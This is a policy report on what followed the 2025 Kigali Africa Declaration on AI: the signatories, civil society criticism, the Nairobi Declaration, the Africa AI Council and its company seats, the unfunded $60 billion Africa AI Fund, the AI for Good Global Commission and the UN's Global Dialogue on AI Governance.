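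The declaration makes no one responsible for these safeguards. It does not require anyone to test a system before using it, report accidents or compensate people harmed by a system. It does not mention surveillance, elections or weapons, or address the loss of control over very capable models. The AU strategy goes further on nearly all of this. It discusses surveillance and AI-made disinformation, plans technical standards for safety and an annual conference on AI safety and security, and calls for the AU Commission to lead Africa's part in global debates about "existential risks".

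Almost everything therefore depends on national law. The declaration requires data practices to comply with each country's data protection law, and it leaves the rest to national AI policies. If an automated system wrongly refuses a woman a loan, for example, she has a right to an explanation only if her country's law grants one. Without such a law, the declaration gives her nothing to take to court, even if her government signed it.

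### Who signed

The published list, which AI Expo Africa credits to C4IR Rwanda, has 54 names, of which 52 are states and two are organisations, the African Union and Smart Africa. CIL (2025), the international law centre at the National University of Singapore, gives the same breakdown. The African Union has 55 members, and the three missing from the list are the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic.

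Other reports conflict with this. Okolo's essay gives 49 of 55 countries, which could be an early count. *Mozambique Signs the Africa Declaration on AI* gives 54 countries, most likely because its author counted the two organisations as states. Werner (2025), in *African Leaders Sign Landmark AI Declaration in Kigali, Pledge $60 Billion Fund*, reported that all 55 AU members had endorsed the text. He may have reasoned that the AU's signature covered every member, but in that case 52 of them probably would not have needed to sign individually.

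On 6 April 2025, the organisers' web page had a link from C4IR Rwanda to the declaration but did not show the signatories, so it cannot be used to establish how many states signed. A copy of the list from June 2025 has the same 54 names, and there are no reports of a state signing later. The best-supported figure is therefore 52 states.

None of the three absent governments seems to have publicly explained its absence. At the time, Congo was accusing Rwanda of waging war on its territory, so a political reason is plausible but unproven. Tanzania's absence is harder to explain, because the organisers' page listed its education minister, Adolf Mkenda, among the summit's "thought leaders".

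### Civil society's responses

On the eve of the summit, before the declaration was signed, speakers at an independent webinar criticised the $2.9 trillion forecast for Africa's economy, according to CIPESA, a digital rights organisation that works in eastern and southern Africa. They also said that governments made AI policy without including enough people and had failed to invest in an AI workforce.

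Pollicy, a Ugandan group that works on data and technology, was friendlier. In *Beyond the Global AI Summit on Africa*, it called the event a "much needed platform" for rethinking AI as a means of fairer development. It also helped write a more demanding joint statement, which CIPESA published in August 2025 as *Making AI More Participatory and Inclusive for the Benefit of All Africans*. Mozilla, the Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA) and several others contributed, and the statement had 25 signatories by then. It addresses African leaders and the organisers and co-chairs of the Kigali summit. It praises the discussions there and calls for decent AI jobs, meaningful public participation in governing AI, and money for inclusive ways of developing it.

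The groups directed their demands at the summit as a whole, but the demands also reveal gaps in the declaration. The declaration mentions civil society once, as a source of experts for the council, and provides for no public consultation. It does not mention jobs, which is a strange omission for a summit about Africa's workforce, and it leaves out the people who label data or moderate content for foreign AI companies, often for low pay.

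Some campaigners have since turned to a body of their own. By October 2026 an Africa Public Interest AI Council, separate from Smart Africa's, was preparing to advise governments on public participation, local languages, data ownership and the risks of AI to democracy, as Njaaga reported in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*

### The Nairobi Declaration of 2026

On 12 May 2026, thirteen months after the Kigali summit, African governments and France adopted *The Africa Forward 2026 Summit Declaration* (2026), usually called the Nairobi Declaration, at the Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi. Presidents William Ruto of Kenya and Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the summit. The declaration also has a long section on AI, much of which resembles the Kigali declaration, including the parts on regional data centres, compute, local datasets, data flows across borders and a larger role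 for the continental free trade area.

The Nairobi text never mentions the Kigali declaration. On AI governance, it builds on the 2025 Paris summit, the AU's strategy and the UN's Global Digital Compact. The Kigali declaration also cites all three, so the resemblance between the two texts probably comes from shared sources. The omission suggests that the Kigali declaration had not become the standard reference for African AI policy, since the Nairobi text would have been an obvious place to cite it.

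The Nairobi text is more specific about sovereignty. Its signatories support "African-led ownership, hosting, processing, and value creation" from data and AI systems, which clarifies part of what "sovereign compute" left vague. They also name particular dangers, including disinformation, AI-generated abuse and harm to children. Ngugi (2026), in *The Tech Ambitions Inside the Africa Forward Summit Declaration*, interpreted the text's "third path" for Africa as independence from both American and Chinese technology, though the text names neither country. The signatories also promise "co-governance" with French companies and institutions, so African governments would be reducing their dependence on some foreign partners with the help of another.

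East African ministers have adopted their own AI declaration, also in Kigali, with plans for a regional technology fund, according to infojubjub's *East African Nations Launch Historic AI Declaration and Tech Fund*, which summarises a Tanzania Times report. Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are missing from the continental declaration, but both belong to the East African Community, so the regional declaration could include them if their ministers signed it.

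## What became of the council, the fund and Africa's seat in global talks

The signatories in Kigali counted on an Africa AI Council to coordinate their plans and an Africa AI Fund to pay for many of them. By December 2026 the council had members and working groups but few public results, and the fund had apparently not begun. Kagame had gained a larger role in global talks as co-chair of the AI for Good Global Commission, which can make recommendations but not rules.

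### Forming the Africa AI Council

Smart Africa announced the council on 4 February 2025 at an AI meeting in Rabat, Morocco. It planned to present all 15 members at the Kigali summit, CIO Africa (2025) reported. *40 African Nations Unite to Form AI Council* (Njoya, 2025) reports that Smart Africa's steering committee approved the council in Kigali on 3 April. The ministers endorsed it in the declaration the next day, but nobody named the members.

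Smart Africa was still taking nominations in September 2025. Its board, chaired by Kagame, established the council that November, seven months later than planned. *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a Smart Africa press release carried by allAfrica, reports that more than 400 people of 57 nationalities applied. Smart Africa ran the selection with the African Union Commission and the ITU. Some of the delay may reflect well on the organisers, because an open call takes longer than choosing fifteen people they already know.

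It is less clear whether the council presented its promised operational roadmap. The Star (2025) reported in April 2025 that it would do so at that year's Transform Africa Summit, which took place in Conakry in November. Smart Africa's release from the same month contains no roadmap.

Seven of the council's members are the ministers responsible for digital policy in Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. Smart Africa calls the other eight "independent members". South Africa and Egypt, two of the four countries with most of Africa's data centres, have no minister on the council.

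| Independent member | Position when appointed |
|---|---|
| Paulin Basinga | Director for Africa, Gates Foundation |
| Karim Beguir | Founder and chief executive, InstaDeep |
| Chenai Chair | Director, Masakhane African Languages Hub |
| Akua Gyekye | Head of government affairs for Africa, Microsoft |
| Vukosi Marivate | Chair of data science, University of Pretoria; co-founder, Lelapa AI |
| Walid Naffati | Head and chief editor, Tunisie Haut Débit |
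| Alex Okosi | Head of Google's business in sub-Saharan Africa |
| Yasser Shaker | Chief executive, Orange Middle East and Africa |

The council's mandate is to give "strategic, actionable recommendations". It cannot oblige a government to follow them.

### Company seats and sovereignty

The council's independent members are independent of governments, but half of them work for Google, Microsoft, Orange or the Gates Foundation, all of which are headquartered outside Africa. Lacina Koné, Smart Africa's chief executive, presented the council as a way to make Africa "a creator, not merely a consumer" of AI, and two of the companies he gave seats to are among the largest sellers of AI to Africa.

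If the council advised governments to keep health records in African-owned data centres, for example, Google and Microsoft would lose business because both sell cloud storage. Microsoft's seat is particularly awkward because Gyekye already represents the company in its dealings with African governments. The Gates Foundation doesn't sell cloud services, but it supported the drafting of the declaration and pays for part of the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, so it now helps set priorities that it also funds.

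On the other hand, the council needs people who know the cost of running a data centre where the power fails daily, and few ministries employ anyone who does. The companies also have money and processors, so governments will have to bargain with them whether or not the companies sit on a council. The Gates Foundation has already followed its Kigali pledge with a grant. The four members are a minority of the fifteen and can only help write advice.

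This defence works better for some subjects than for others. Company staff can usefully advise on how much electricity a cluster of processors needs, but they are much less suitable for questions about who may own it. A minister can also ask Microsoft for advice without giving it a seat. Smart Africa could address much of the problem by publishing members' interests and having them withdraw from discussions that affect their employers, but its release mentions no such rule.

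Choosing companies also left less room for others. The declaration promised experts from civil society, and Chair's language hub is probably the closest the council has to a civil society group. The council has no one from a trade union or a digital rights group, though the people who label data for foreign AI companies have as much at stake in its advice as Orange does.

### Working groups and the AI Leaders Collective

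The council works through six groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. These match six of the declaration's seven commitments, and the seventh is to support institutions such as the council.

The Africa AI Council held its first in-person meeting in Barcelona alongside the Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade fair that many ministers already attend. In March, Wolfenden (2026) reported in *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* that Didier Nkurikiyimfura, Smart Africa's director of emerging technologies and AI, had outlined progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships. The short report describes no recommendation, model law or technical standard that a government could adopt.

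Smart Africa's next notable announcement came on 1 December 2026, when it launched the AI Leaders Collective to help the six groups. It did so with the Digital Impact Alliance (DIAL), its partner for six years in a network for data policymakers. According to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026), a working group picks one question, and officials, researchers and company staff from Africa and elsewhere spend a short "sprint" comparing what they have tried and why it worked or failed. The infrastructure group might ask, for example, how to price computing time so that universities can afford it. Someone who had run a national computing centre could then explain which subsidies reached researchers.

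The sprints could be more useful than another conference, since each should end with an answer that outsiders can judge. Smart Africa announced them a year after naming the council, to help it work, but gave no dates for the first sprints and did not explain how it would choose participants.

None of the six groups deals specifically with safety, which presumably falls to the governance group along with regulation, standards and ethics. Brookings published a proposal that the council create a task force on AI safety and security, which would fill one of the larger gaps in the declaration. The council does not appear to have created a separate group for this, since the list of groups in December 2026 matched the themes Smart Africa had announced in November 2025.

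### The $60 billion fund

Kagame said in November 2025 that Smart Africa was "structuring" the Africa AI Fund. Structuring a fund normally means deciding who contributes, who bears the first losses, who picks the projects and what investors get back. Smart Africa is therefore the closest thing the fund has to a manager, although designing a fund is not the same as running it.

Two months later the fund was still "largely on paper", according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). The article found no funding formula, no public timetable and no division of the cost between governments, development banks and investors. It also recalled two officials' comments to reporters in May 2025. A Senegalese official expected nothing concrete before the next African Union summit, because it was unclear who would govern the fund. A Moroccan representative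 was more hopeful, seeing a sign of serious intent in someone having at least costed the fund.

Parts of the News Ghana article are unreliable. It lists the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the signatories, but the country is not on the published list. It also called the council's structure unclear in mid-January 2026, two months after Smart Africa had named all 15 members. Its claim that the council's authority is unclear is better supported. The article's own description of the council as the fund's overseer is an example of the confusion, since the declaration does not assign the council that role.

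Its main finding still holds. On 28 July, Munga (2026) wrote in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* that the fund was "yet to take off". Munga studies African technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment and used to advise Kenya's government. The AI Leaders Collective, which Smart Africa launched in December, was to support investment among other subjects, but the fund does not appear in Africapreneurs' account of the launch. None of these accounts identifies a contributor, a binding pledge or a payment. As of December 2026, the fund probably has a target and a sponsor but no money.

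The fund's target is far larger than the sums committed to African AI so far. It is 8,000 times the $7.5 million that the Gates Foundation announced for Rwanda's hub, and about 3,500 times the hub's later total of roughly $17 million. According to News Ghana, African start-ups raised a little over $200 million for AI in two years. At that rate, they would take about 600 years to raise as much as the fund is meant to hold.

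It may be fairer to compare the Africa AI Fund with another public plan. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP), both experienced institutions, aim to raise up to $10 billion for African AI by 2035, one-sixth of the fund's target. That is about $1 billion a year, and at that rate the fund would not reach its target until the 2080s.

However, $60 billion is not extravagant compared with what Africa lacks. The African Development Bank estimates, as Munga notes, that the continent falls $68 billion to $100 billion short of the infrastructure finance it needs every year, so the whole fund would not cover one year's gap.

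Governments can provide only a small share of the fund. African public debt averaged 66% of GDP in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, according to News Ghana, which cites the African Development Bank. Most of the money would have to come from investors who expect a return, which would affect what the fund buys. Investors can earn a return from a data centre that charges its customers, but not from a new school curriculum or an open dataset of crop diseases, so governments and foundations would probably still have to pay for those parts of the declaration.

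*East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that a draft AI strategy for the Community was before its ministers in November 2026. The region's ministers have also proposed a technology fund for the Community's members. It might one day invest alongside the Africa AI Fund, but there is no evidence of a formal link, and the two could ask the same donors for money.

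### The AI for Good Global Commission

Kagame, Marc Benioff of Salesforce and ITU head Doreen Bogdan-Martin announced the AI for Good Global Commission in early July 2026. The ITU provides the commission's secretariat, and Bogdan-Martin is its permanent vice-chair. According to its *Strategic Overview*, the commission aims to "help identify practical pathways" towards trusted and useful AI.

The commission has no power to make rules. According to the ITU's page *About the Commission*, it works by convening, examining and advocating. Commissioners meet once a year at the AI for Good Global Summit and issue non-binding "calls to action", which are short statements of shared priorities with initiatives attached. Their three areas of work are trust in AI, access to it (infrastructure and skills, especially in developing countries) and its use on global problems such as disease and hunger.

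ITEdgeNews published a list of 44 founding members, 27 of whom come from companies and investment firms. Eight hold government office, six lead or represent international bodies, and the other three come from a mobile industry association, a technology foundation linked to the Holy See and a group of business leaders. The executives include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

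Whitehead (2026), in *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*, counted eight African members, or 18% of the commission, which is almost exactly Africa's share of the world's population. That count includes Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the Nigerian head of the World Trade Organization, and Khaled El-Enany, the Egyptian head of UNESCO, whose jobs are to serve every region. The other six hold posts in African institutions: Kagame, the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, the African Union's infrastructure commissioner, and the chief executive of the telecoms company MTN. Munga points out that Africa still has more policymakers on the commission than any other region.

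Nigeria's Bosun Tijani and Togo's Cina Lawson also sit on the Africa AI Council, and Google, Microsoft and Orange have staff on both bodies. The overlap could help the African participants bring a common position to the global talks, as Munga recommends. It also lets three large companies argue their case in both the African and the global discussions.

### Critics of the commission

Common Dreams, an American progressive news site, described the commission as "full of Big Tech executives". ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026) gave more detailed criticism on 9 July, the day after the first meeting. More than 45 organisations and experts signed it, including CIPESA, Kenya's KICTANet and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London. They objected to the "apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation", and argued that the ITU was departing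 from its tradition of involving governments, companies, researchers and campaigners in internet policy. They asked for seats on the commission and a regular way to contribute to its work.

The ITU may have partly responded to the letter. According to one version of the commission's page, it brings together government, business and international institutions, and new commissioners will join. Another version also includes civil society. Neither version is dated, so civil society could have been added before or after the letter.

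Benioff, quoted in Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026), defends the commission by saying it unites "the people who build AI, deploy it, shape policy, and represent communities". It clearly does bring together people who build and deploy AI, and that matters to Africa. If Kagame wants cheaper processors, Huang can do more about it than most ministers can. Munga sees a chance for the commission to raise private money and "blended" finance, the kind of funding the Africa AI Fund would need. In blended finance, public or charitable funds take the first losses so that private investors will risk their own money.

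The commission also plans to examine how the concentration of computing power and data affects AI's development. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold a great deal of both. Their executives know the subject well, but they would be advising on whether their own companies' position is a problem. This conflict of interest is a stronger objection than the number of executives on the commission, because it would still apply if those four companies were the only ones represented.

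Axios also doubted that such a mixed group could agree on concrete goals while governments disagree about regulation and digital sovereignty. It thought the commission might do best at bringing AI to the 2.2 billion people who are offline. Kagame co-chaired the commission's predecessor, the Broadband Commission, and has praised its results. It issued more than seventy recommendations in fifteen years and helped start Giga, which connects schools to the internet. But Munga notes that the Broadband Commission missed several of its larger targets and that only 36% of Africans use the internet.

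At the launch, Kagame said that "the objective isn't just to have a conversation" and that he wanted "tangible and practical outcomes", according to paulkagame.rw. At the first meeting, on 8 July, commissioners called for urgent action on trust, fair access and practical uses of AI, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). ITU reported no target, budget or deadline.

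The closest thing to follow-up work is ATLAS Umoja, a project to build AI in African languages. Three ministers on the commission, from Nigeria, Namibia and Togo, have promised to support it, and GSMA, the mobile operators' association, presented this as a sign of the commission's momentum. But GSMA's director-general is a commissioner, so the association has an interest in describing the commission favourably, and the ministers could have backed a language project without a commission. The full commission meets once a year and will not meet again until the 2027 summit.

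### The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance

Governments take part more directly in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which UN member states set up in 2025. It held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, immediately before the commission met there. All 54 African UN members can participate on formally equal terms, whereas only four African governments have seats on the commission. allAfrica (2026) reported that companies, academics and campaigners also attended. The signatories of the open letter to the ITU praised the effort to include them.

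The Dialogue does not make binding rules either. Its first co-chairs, the diplomats Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, finished their work on 8 September with an 18-page summary. The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is supposed to go further and look for "common understandings" on the main questions, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The centre argues that including everyone gives the process its legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum everyone will accept.

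American opposition is another obstacle. On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A universal process can continue without American support, but any rules it produced would then do little to constrain the companies that develop many of the strongest models.

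The letter's signatories asked the ITU to explain how the commission relates to the Dialogue. On its pages, the ITU says only that the commission will "complement" the Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel. Munga is more specific and suggests that the commission work out what governments and companies should do about the findings in the panel's annual reports.

The Dialogue is the better place for an African government without a seat on the commission to argue about rules, because its own minister can speak there. On the commission, it has to hope that Kagame or a Nigerian colleague will speak for it. The commission is more promising for getting processors and finance, since the people who control them are members.
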